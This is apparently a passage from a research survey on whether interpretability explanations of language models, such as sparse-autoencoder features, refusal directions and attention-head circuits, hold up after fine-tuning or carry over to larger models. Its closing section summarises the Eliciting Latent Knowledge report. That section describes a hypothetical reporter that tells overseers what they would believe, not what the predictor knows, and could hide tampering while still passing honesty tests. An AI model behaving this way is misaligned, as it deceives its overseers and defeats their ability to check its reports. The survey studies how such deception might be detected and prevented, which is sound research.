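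Wilam then removed neurons from the final model to see which ones it relied on. Removing a construct's current set raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing a random set of the same size. For the set from the 4% mark, the difference was 0.14, which Wilam could not distinguish from no effect. A linear probe identified the constructs almost perfectly at all three trained checkpoints where Wilam tried one, so the information was still present even though different neurons carried it. These neurons seem to come from a fairly stable pool, since 57% of those that left a construct's set later returned to it, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside the set that joined it.

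Wilam thinks the most likely explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that noise in training moves the model from one set to another. If so, labels for a model's neurons may not stay accurate after further training, even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job. But smaller circuits may be more stable. Wilam cites a study of subject–verb agreement in Pythia models in which the number of relevant neurons fell from 555 to a few dozen, most of which then persisted. The bracket counter is closer to that case because it has only seven nodes.

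The turnover slowed for all 169 constructs when OpenCoder's developers lowered the learning rate towards the end of a run. They changed the training data at the same time, so either change could have caused the slowdown. Wilam studied a single training run and could not have detected a gradual settling that began after about 500 billion of the run's 2 trillion tokens.

### Fine-tuning and existing mechanisms

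Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, so one would expect it to leave more of a model intact. An influential 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues supported this view. They examined how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box, and found that fine-tuned versions used largely the same circuit. The circuit worked better after fine-tuning, even in a version fine-tuned on arithmetic. Later researchers asked whether fine-tuning also preserves features in general.

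Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, ran base models' SAEs on two fine-tuned models. The first was a version of Mistral-7B trained on maths problems. Its activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.965 with the base model's. The SAE still worked reasonably well and individual features mostly behaved as before, a good example of directions keeping both their position and their meaning. The second was a version of Gemma 2B trained to follow instructions and then trained on Python. The similarity was only 0.669 and the SAE was much less accurate, although some features still seemed to transfer.

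The good result for Mistral comes from testing on the ordinary text used to train the SAE. Training on maths was unlikely to change how the model processes such text, so the result is weaker evidence about features on maths problems, where it matters most whether the old explanations hold.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They first ran each base model's SAE on conversations instead of ordinary text, which raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model then added only another 2 to 3%. The SAEs therefore described the chat models nearly as well as they described the base models.

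To find out whether this was just because the activations were similar, the team looked at the tokens where they were not. At 13 to 17% of tokens, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well there, but it used different features to do so. If A is the set of features active in the base model and B the set active in the chat model, the overlap

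|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

was between 0.1 and 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, by which they mean a change in when a fixed direction is active. Xu and colleagues use the same term for a change in the direction itself.

Given this result, a low reconstruction error from an old SAE on a new model shows only that the old directions can still describe the activations. The old labels are accurate only if the same features are also active on the same text, which reconstruction error doesn't measure.

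### Old features that learned to refuse

Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B because the chat model refuses harmful requests and the base model doesn't. Other researchers had shown that a single direction controls this behaviour. This direction is the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests.

The team used the base model's dictionary for both models and listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in each. The two lists had only five features in common. For each list, the team fitted a weighted sum of its features' directions to the refusal direction, then removed that sum from the chat model's activations or added it to them.

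| Measure | Features chosen in the chat model | Features chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

The features from the first list strongly affect whether the chat model refuses, and their directions all existed already in the base model's dictionary. On this reading, chat training put old directions to a new use. Someone who had labelled them in the base model would correctly understand where the labels came from but wouldn't know that the features now help determine whether the model complies.

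The evidence for reuse is weaker than it looks, though. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means that the 64 directions together account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. A frozen SAE can express activations only in terms of old directions, so a partly new direction that overlapped with several old ones would have given much the same result. Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder on the same pair of models and found several refusal features that seemed specific to the chat model. Each method is biased towards the result reported, because a frozen SAE can't contain new features and a crosscoder tends to split reused ones. Chat training may well have both reused old features and created new ones. Researchers could settle the question by removing the apparently new directions and testing whether the old ones account for refusal, then doing the reverse.

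### Similar activations, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that a high similarity between activations can be misleading. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model that could already follow instructions, separately on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for each of three tasks and 50 for the fourth. Chopra then applied an SAE from before the fine-tuning, with about 262,000 features, to the activations on held-out examples of the same task. The table gives cosine similarities between the original and fine-tuned models.

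| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School maths problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests (safety training) | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

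The activations hardly moved, but in the late layer the pattern of active features changed a great deal. A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity is

(10 × 10 − 1 × 1) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

because the large first entry dominates it. Yet a feature that reads the second entry has gone from active to silent. A few large components that every token shares can hide changes in the smaller ones, which may be the ones with interpretable meanings.

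On the other hand, the feature similarities could exaggerate the change. These SAEs set a feature to zero whenever it falls below its threshold, so with a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 is recorded as a drop to 0. A dictionary of this size may also contain several near-duplicates, and a switch between two of them would count as a large change even if the meaning were almost the same. It would help to compare the effect of fine-tuning with that of random changes to the activations of the same size, but Chopra doesn't report this comparison. The contrast between early and late layers appears on all four tasks and is probably the most reliable part of the result.

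Chopra also tried to identify indirectly which features fine-tuning switches on or off. Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, pushed the original model's activations along each one, and recorded which features switched on or off. Many were unrelated to the task. Among the few features listed for layer 22, those for computer code were the largest group for both maths (5 of 20) and sentence judgements (4 of 10), although neither task involves programming.

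The paper's claim that safety training mainly affects early layers has a more serious problem. It rests on a count of 30 flipped features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, whereas the other tasks had at least as many in the later layer. The method keeps ten features for each direction it flags as unusual, so these counts represent only three flagged directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The similarities in the table show no such reversal, since safety training changed the features in layer 22 much more than those in layer 7.

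### What reinforcement learning changes

Du and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps and analysed them with their pooled SAE, which has 12,288 features, 32 of them active at a time. The overlap between each checkpoint's active features and the starting model's fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. If overlap was measured on the 32 features active for each prompt, about 27 of them were the same at the end as at the start. Later layers changed more. The average activity of the most altered feature moved by 0.013 in layer 6 and by 0.060 in layer 27, the last one they examined.

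The features that grew stronger were mostly for arithmetic operators and layout, such as paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step. Features for the people, objects and units in the problems grew weaker. The training rewarded an answer only if it was correct and in a required format, so the team scored correctness and format separately. They also added the strengthened features' directions to the starting model's activations, without any reinforcement learning.

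| Measure | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | Starting model with features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| In the required format, right or wrong | 9.2% | 53.3% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement came from presenting answers properly, and strengthening existing features was enough to reproduce it. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern agrees with Prakash and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning mostly strengthens what is already there. An old explanation should remain largely accurate here, since the features are more active but keep their directions and apparently their meanings.

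Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The team also found a small set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the starting model recovered little of the improvement. During an answer, their activity faded in the starting model but continued in the trained one. A description of what each feature stands for could still be right in both models, but an account of how the starting model solves a problem would miss this important change.

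The study doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning creates new features. The dictionary leaves over half the variance unexplained, and the main measurements cover only the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. Du and colleagues designed an artificial test with known new features to check whether their method detects them, but report no results from it. Six hundred steps on a small model is also very little reinforcement learning compared with what current leading models receive.

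### How much training an explanation can withstand

The amount of training clearly matters, but a component's location and type seem to matter as much. Training on Chopra's 50 examples of tool use changed late features more than training on 2,000 maths problems changed early ones. An explanation of an early-layer feature has a good chance of still being correct after a short round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and researchers could probably keep using it after a few spot checks. Late-layer features need retesting even after light training, especially on the kind of text the model has just trained on.

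Chat training calls for more caution, because it changes how models respond to harmful requests, and the features involved are the ones overseers most want to monitor. The base model's dictionary is still worth keeping as a list of candidate features. But researchers should test every safety-relevant feature label on conversations and intervene on the feature to see what it now does. They should also train a new dictionary, since the old one can't reveal features that chat training added.

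Continued pretraining is the hardest case. Descriptions of well-formed features seem to last fairly well, but researchers would have to find the features' directions again at each checkpoint. Lists of the neurons that carry a construct also go out of date. A lower learning rate may help, though nobody has separated its effect from the effect of changing the data.

Developers could also try to keep features from changing much during further training. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen SAE as a fixed set of coordinates, measures how far each feature's activation moves from its value in the original model, and regularises training to limit that movement. This is a gentler form of freezing that constrains the features' activations but lets the weights change. However, it protects only what the SAE can represent, so new features could still form in the part of the activations that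 the SAE does not explain. Later layers could also use the old features differently, as they could with frozen weights.

Most of these studies measured directions, activations or reconstruction error and used the descriptions only to name what they found, which is the largest gap in the evidence. To test the descriptions directly, researchers could fix a set of them before further training, have someone use them to predict where each feature will be active in the later model, and score the predictions on new text. Running the same test on two SAEs trained on one unchanged model would show how many failures to expect from the method alone. Without that baseline, researchers can't tell what fraction of a model's feature descriptions a given amount of training makes wrong.

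## Do larger models use the same circuits as smaller ones?

A successor trained from scratch shares no weights with its source, so an explanation can apply to both only if training led them to the same solution. This is plausible for a simple task, which may have only a few good solutions. If large models solve such tasks the way small ones do, researchers could work out a circuit in a small model, where this is easier, and then look for it in a large one.

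### Algorithm, component and position

Two models share an algorithm if they reach the answer by the same steps, even if they use different kinds of components for those steps or have them at different depths. For example, the bracket counter uses one attention head to write the signal kv/n and another to compare it with a threshold t. A larger model could make the comparison with a feed-forward neuron that computes max(0, kv/n − t), which is active in exactly the same cases. The larger model would make the same mistake on long lists, but a researcher who searched it for a thresholding head would find none. Both steps could also come much later in the network, as long as they stayed in order.

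A head's number within its layer means even less, since the order of heads is as arbitrary as that of neurons. The layer might be more informative. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this on one of the simplest kinds of head, which attends to the preceding token. Trott measured this attention in four Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each. The heads emerged at nearly the same time in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens, though slightly earlier in the larger ones. Their position varied considerably more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes.

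### One circuit in two sizes of GPT-2

The best-known circuit that carries over to larger models is the one for identifying indirect objects. After "When Anna and Tom arrived, Anna gave a book to", a model should predict "Tom". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small does this in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "Anna" has appeared twice. Inhibition heads then pass on a signal to avoid that name, and mover heads copy the name that remains.

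Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt where the other name was repeated, let the change affect only chosen later parts of the model, and measured the effect on the answer. They found all the kinds of head from the smaller model, with largely the same functions.

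However, one of them, the negative mover head, behaves differently in the two models. Negative mover heads lower the score of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 Small they attend to all the names, perhaps to hedge the prediction. In GPT-2 Medium the negative head attends only to the repeated name, so it lowers the score of the wrong answer, and it had the largest direct effect of any head. A researcher who relied on the description from GPT-2 Small would have wrongly expected this head to hurt the larger model's performance.

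The team then used the explanation to predict how to fix errors on another task. The prompt described three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. The inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they spread their signal over both right and wrong colours. If they worked as they did for names, directing them at the wrong colours should improve the model's accuracy.

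Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%. The 93.7% figure is not very impressive in itself, because the repair needed the right answer in advance and the negative head would lower the score of any colour it was made to attend to. The mover heads, which the researchers did not alter, provide better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as the account of GPT-2 Small implied they should.

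### Heads that find the next item

Some components recur much more widely. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "January" into "February". They looked for them by following one short path through the model:

scores = W_U W_OV MLP₀(token)

MLP₀ is the first feed-forward layer, applied to the token's embedding. W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices, and W_U converts the result into a score for each possible next token. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. The team called it a successor head if it passed for more than half the tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters.

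They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The definition does not depend on which layer a head is in, so this is evidence that the heads have the same function across models, but not that they are in the same position.

In Pythia-1.4B, the team also used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the head's input that represent the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 was active on "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". A linear probe trained only on numerals to detect the last digit also correctly classified 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and days. The head can therefore apply one operation to many sequences, which may be why so many models learn it. Gould and colleagues saw similar representations in other models, but they claim only a weak form of universality.

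### The same steps with different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked whole circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects, choosing pronouns of the right gender, and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one.

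They worked out the indirect-object circuit of Pythia-160M by hand, then checked for its steps in the larger models and at earlier points in training. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have done that job. The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed.

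Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when others took over. The main successor head lost its role late in training, just as a head six layers higher gained it. Tigges and colleagues suspect that self-repair helps keep performance steady during such changes.

The circuits also differed between sizes. The larger models used heads that detect duplicate tokens, whereas Pythia-160M detected the repeated name without them. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more parts, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. In all the Pythia models, negative heads helped by making the wrong name less likely, as in GPT-2 Medium. The three-step description therefore carries over between sizes quite well, but a list of heads does not.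 With a ratio of 50%, a larger model could still be doing part of the task in some other way.

### Where the important heads are

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) ablated attention heads one at a time in six models performing the indirect-object task. The table gives the layer (counting from 0) of each model's most important head and how many heads Venkatesh had to remove to destroy 80% of the model's preference for the right name.

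| Model | Layers | Layer of most important head | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 1 |

Relative depth would have been a good guide to the head's location in the two larger Pythia models, where it is halfway through the network, but useless in Qwen2.5, where the most important head moves from the last layer to the first.

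Venkatesh concludes that the larger Qwen models reorganise the circuit around a single head. A simpler explanation is that removing this head breaks something more basic. The head is in layer 0, so it reads only the tokens' starting vectors and cannot use a signal from earlier inhibition heads. Ablating layer 0 also removed over 90% of the same two models' accuracy at recalling facts, a very different task. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to the Qwen models sharing keys and values among groups of heads, but the two families also differ in their training data and tokenizers. The most important head in an ablation test may not be the one that performs the step a researcher is looking for.

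*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) compares kinds of attention head more directly, by matching their attention patterns to a library of short programs. The same basic kinds appeared in the earliest layers of all the models it covers, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. Most matches in the Llama model were only moderate, which the paper takes to mean that the library has the right families of head but lacks the variants that larger models use.

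### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If a small model's circuit has a counterpart in a larger model, we should be able to learn where it is. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a learned map between the components of two models. The map takes a list of which parts of the small model matter for a task and predicts which parts of the large one do, whereas a stitching map converts activations.

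The method starts with an importance score for every attention head and feed-forward layer in the small model. This is an estimate, calculated from gradients, of how much the answer would change if the component had the activation it has on a corrupted prompt, such as one with the other name repeated. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, this gives a row s of 528 scores. An alignment matrix W, with 528 rows and 700 columns, turns them into a score for each component of the 3-billion-parameter model:

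ŝ = sW

The sigmoid function σ then converts each score into a number between 0 and 1, which gives a soft mask:

m = σ(ŝ)

To test the mask, the team runs the large model on the corrupted prompt and partly restores each component j to its activation A on the original prompt:

Ã_j = m_j A_j(original) + (1 − m_j) A_j(corrupted)

Suppose a small model has two components with scores (2, 0), and the first row of W is (2, −2, 1). The predicted scores for a large model with three components are then (4, −4, 2), and the mask is about (0.98, 0.02, 0.88). If the large model's first component has an activation of 5 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, its masked activation is about 4.9. With the same two activations, the second component's would be about 1.1.

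If the mask selects the right components, the large model should give its original answer despite the corrupted prompt. Training therefore adjusts W to minimise

loss = KL(P_original ‖ P_restored) + λ × (average of m)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions on the original prompt and its predictions after the partial restoration. The second penalises large masks, because restoring everything would make the first term zero without identifying anything. The method changes only W and does not need a known circuit for the large model. But it needs many runs of that model, so it saves computation only if researchers reuse W for several tasks.

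### How well the predictions work

Shao and colleagues rank the large model's components by predicted score, keep the top few, and corrupt the rest. They calculate faithfulness as

f = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

where each term is performance on the task. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and report the area under the curve. A ranking whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score 1, and higher scores are possible if leaving components out improves performance.

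The table gives results for Llama-3 from 1 to 3 billion parameters. "Direct attribution" calculates importance scores in the larger model itself. "Held-out" means W was trained on the other five tasks.

| Task | Random W | Direct attribution | W trained on the same task | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
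| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The held-out column matters most for transfer because when W is trained and tested on the same task, it can learn a good mask for the large model without relying much on the small model's scores. On held-out tasks, the average is 0.44, higher than the 0.38 from direct attribution.

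That advantage comes entirely from arithmetic, where direct attribution did no better than a random matrix. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averages 0.44 and the held-out predictions average 0.41. The arithmetic tasks also resembled W's training tasks, because when addition was held out, the five training tasks included subtraction, and vice versa. The same is true of the two sets of science questions. Only indirect objects and multiple choice had no similar training task, and on those the predictions beat direct attribution by 0.03 and 0.01, respectively.

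Several controls suggest that W had learned a real correspondence. Shuffling its columns after training lowered the average to about 0.27. Shuffling the small model's scores lowered it to about 0.30, though the easy science questions still scored 0.40. A fixed matrix that linked layers by relative depth scored 0.25 on every task, so matching layers by depth alone did not help. None of these controls tested W on the small model's unshuffled scores from a different task. If those scores worked equally well, W would have learned which components of the large model matter in general rather than for the specific task.

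### When a prediction beats direct measurement

It is odd that a prediction from a small model could identify a large model's circuit better than measurements on the large model itself. Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution works better in small models, which would make the scores from those models less noisy. But in their own Llama-3 results, direct attribution did better in larger models, averaging 0.31 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.38 in the 3-billion one and 0.73 in the 8-billion one.

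The training objective seems a more likely reason. Direct attribution estimates each component's importance from gradients, whereas W is trained on the actual effect of restoring the large model's components. When the team trained W to predict the large model's attribution scores instead, the held-out average fell to 0.31. A useful comparison would be a mask trained the same way on the large model, but without any information from the small one. If this mask did as well on a new task as the held-out predictions, the small model's circuit would have contributed little.

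The table below gives averages for all six pairs of models. Results for Qwen-2.5 leave out addition.

| Smaller and larger model | Direct attribution | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B and 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B and 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3B and 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B and 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B and 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

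For Llama-3, the predictions are about as good for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the 3-billion one, but they fall behind direct attribution because it is so much better on the larger model. For Qwen-2.5, the predictions are barely above the random baseline. Some controls also fail outside the main pair. With another way of calculating importance, shuffled scores from the smallest Qwen model predicted the multiple-choice circuit of the largest with a score of 0.57, while the best result with the real scores was 0.37.

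The scores are low in absolute terms too. The baseline of 0.25 probably reflects how the area is calculated. If a ranking recovers nothing with half the components and everything only when all are kept, a straight line between those two points gives an area of ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25. On that reading, 0.44 is about a quarter of the way from the baseline to a perfect ranking. A ranking with that score can suggest which components to examine first, but it is far from good enough to replace examining them.

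However, a failed prediction is weak evidence that two models differ. Shao and colleagues also tried their method on GPT-2 Small and Medium, where Merullo and colleagues had found the same indirect-object circuit by hand. Direct attribution scored 1.42 on that task, but the held-out prediction scored 0.25, no better than random, so the method missed a correspondence that almost certainly exists.

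### How finely to draw a circuit

Whether two circuits count as the same also depends on what is being compared. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and must predict the target. The team varied only how common the words were, and ran each extraction three times on fresh samples.

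The researchers compared circuits by their edges, the individual connections between heads and feed-forward layers. They measured overlap as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits for words of different frequency had an average overlap of only 0.37, and two circuits for equally common words had an overlap of only 0.39. The low overlap between circuits for common and rare words is therefore little evidence that they use separate mechanisms. In the smallest model, the corresponding figures were 0.76 and 0.80.

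The circuits for different frequency bands mostly did the same thing. Edges found for only one band helped with the other bands 81 to 97% as much as with their own. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

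This makes edge overlap a poor way to compare models of different sizes. Two extractions from one model share so few edges that a low overlap between a small and a large model would be almost no evidence that their circuits differ. The overlap also falls as models grow, so larger models will tend to look more idiosyncratic than they are. Coarser comparisons have the opposite weakness. When the team kept every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, instead of only the selected ones, accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points. A circuit described as a set of heads can therefore seem to explain a behaviour that depends heavily on connections nobody identified.

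Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on one version of a task about linking entities recovered 39% of the model's performance on another version, while the circuit found on that other version recovered 93%. Their overlap was 0.46, higher than in the Pythia model where circuits were largely interchangeable. Running each circuit on the other's inputs is a much better test than counting shared edges. Researchers can't do this directly between models, so they have to test whether each step of the explanation has the predicted effect in the larger model.

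### Tasks that small models can already do

Successor heads recur across a nearly 400-fold range of parameter counts, and the steps of the indirect-object circuit recur across an 18-fold range within Pythia. Learned alignment has been tested across at most an eightfold gap, with mixed results. Venkatesh notes that when earlier work applied the usual methods to a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, they still located the relevant components but only partly explained what those components represented.

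The range of tasks is much narrower. Most involve copying a word, choosing between two names, continuing a sequence or getting the grammar right. The science questions are harder, but for those the researchers compared only which components matter and did not work out an algorithm. Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that even small models can learn, and nearly all their models performed equally well. One would most expect different models to share a method under these conditions. The team warns that harder tasks, which allow more varied algorithms, may show a different pattern.

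*Weight Patching* (2026) goes somewhat beyond such exercises by studying how models follow instructions. It identifies heads in Llama-3.2-3B that attend strongly to the words of an instruction, and finds heads that do the same in Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. But the heads had to be located separately in each model, and the fact that they attend to the same kinds of words doesn't establish that later layers use the heads' output in the same way.

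For a simple skill, a small model's circuit is a good first hypothesis about how a larger model performs it. A researcher could check whether a larger model makes the mistakes the bracket counter predicts before searching it for any particular head. If the small model lacks a skill, it has no circuit for the researcher to start from.

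## What if the successor predicts the world in a new way?

A successor could have the same skill as its source but use a completely different method. For example, the source might forecast the weather by comparing today's pressure map with past ones, while the successor simulates the movement of the air. Every inherited part could still work as described while contributing almost nothing to the successor's forecasts. The most detailed analysis of this problem is theoretical and grew out of the question of how to get honest answers from a model that has more knowledge than its overseers.

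### Translating a model's knowledge or simulating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage also looks good if a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture. The predictor can predict that footage correctly only if its internal state contains some information about the tampering. The problem is how to extract that information.

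The obvious method is to train a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for scenes they understand, so the reporter trains on those and has to generalise to the rest. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator works out from the predictor's state what is in the room and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage the predictor expects. If the tampering doesn't show on camera, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe, while the translator answers correctly that it is gone.

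Penalising complexity is one way to favour the translator. The simulator needs a complete model of how people picture the world and reason about it, whereas the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state. But the translator can become more complex as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same. Counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents people, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents fields. At some point, the simulator may become simpler than the translator.

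Christiano and colleagues test each training strategy against the worst case. They reject a strategy if they can find one coherent situation in which it would fail, even an unlikely one.

### A chain of reporters

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new strategies and received 197 proposals. A proposal won if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample they had already published. The center's *ELK prize results* lists Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel as winners for proposals to train a sequence of reporters.

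In this approach, developers train gradually stronger predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each with its own reporter R₁, R₂, …, R_N. They penalise the difference between each reporter and the one before it, instead of the complexity of the final reporter. The first predictor is simple enough that translating its state should be the easiest way to answer questions, so R₁ should be a translator. The second predictor is only slightly different, so a small update should keep the reporter honest. Turning the reporter into a simulator would require adding a whole model of human belief, and that change has a fixed minimum size. If the steps between predictors are small enough, keeping the reporter honest always incurs a smaller penalty than turning it into a simulator.

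As a made-up example of how much this could help, suppose that switching to simulation adds 50 arbitrary units of complexity, and that ten honest updates add 10 each.

| Situation | Cost of translation | Cost of simulation | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the final reporter all at once | 100 | 50 | Simulation |
| Each of ten small steps | 10 | 50 | Translation |
| One step that adds a new mode of prediction | 80 | 50 | Simulation |

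The total cost of translation is 100 whether the reporter learns it at once or in ten steps. If c_k is the cost of the honest update at step k and S is the cost of switching, the two conditions for honesty are

all at once: c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N < S

in a chain: c_k < S at every step

A developer can meet the second condition whenever a large step can be divided into smaller ones. Even three equal steps would be enough here, since each would take about 33. The chain fails only if a large step can't be divided, as in the last row.

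The argument applies to more than honesty. A reporter that translates is in effect an explanation of the predictor in human terms, and the chain would keep that explanation up to date through a series of small repairs. Anyone who hopes to carry explanations from model to model is relying on similar repairs.

### Cells and gliders

The center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second mode of prediction, a fundamentally different way of working out what will happen. The center illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

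A cell-based model stores the state of every cell and applies the rules to all of them, while a glider-based model stores a list of gliders with their positions and directions. To predict where a glider will be in 40 steps, the first model applies the rules 40 times, whereas the second moves the glider ten squares along and ten down. The two models agree as long as nothing gets in the glider's way, but there is no obvious model halfway between them.

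A predictor can still move smoothly from one mode to the other by averaging their predictions:

p = (1 − w) p_old + w p_new

If the weight w is 0.01, no predicted probability changes by more than one percentage point. But a direct translator now needs rules for reading the new mode, and those rules are just as complicated at a weight of 0.01 as at 0.9. A small change in the predictor's outputs can therefore cause a jump in the complexity of an honest reporter.

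At first, the reporter could ignore the new mode. To extend the invented example, suppose that ignoring it makes the reporter's answers worse by 1,000w in the same units. Adding a simulator for the new mode becomes worthwhile once w passes 0.05. Adding a translator would become worthwhile only at 0.08, when the reporter would already have the simulator.

The Alignment Research Center thinks the likely result is a mixed reporter, which translates whatever the old mode represents and simulates human beliefs about the rest. This would be hard to notice, because the reporter would still pass honesty tests on anything the old mode handles. It would simulate answers about whatever only the new mode represents, which may well include the plans that people are least able to check. The problem could also spread, because once a reporter contains a simulator, using it for further questions may be easier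 than making the next honest update.

Christiano and colleagues use a more detailed version of the Game of Life to show why translation might be more complex than simulation. The predictor tracks cells, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid and think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every kind of object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. A simulator mostly needs the rules for how the objects behave, and the complexity of those rules grows more slowly, so simulation is simpler if the objects are large enough.

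### Could the predictor do the translating?

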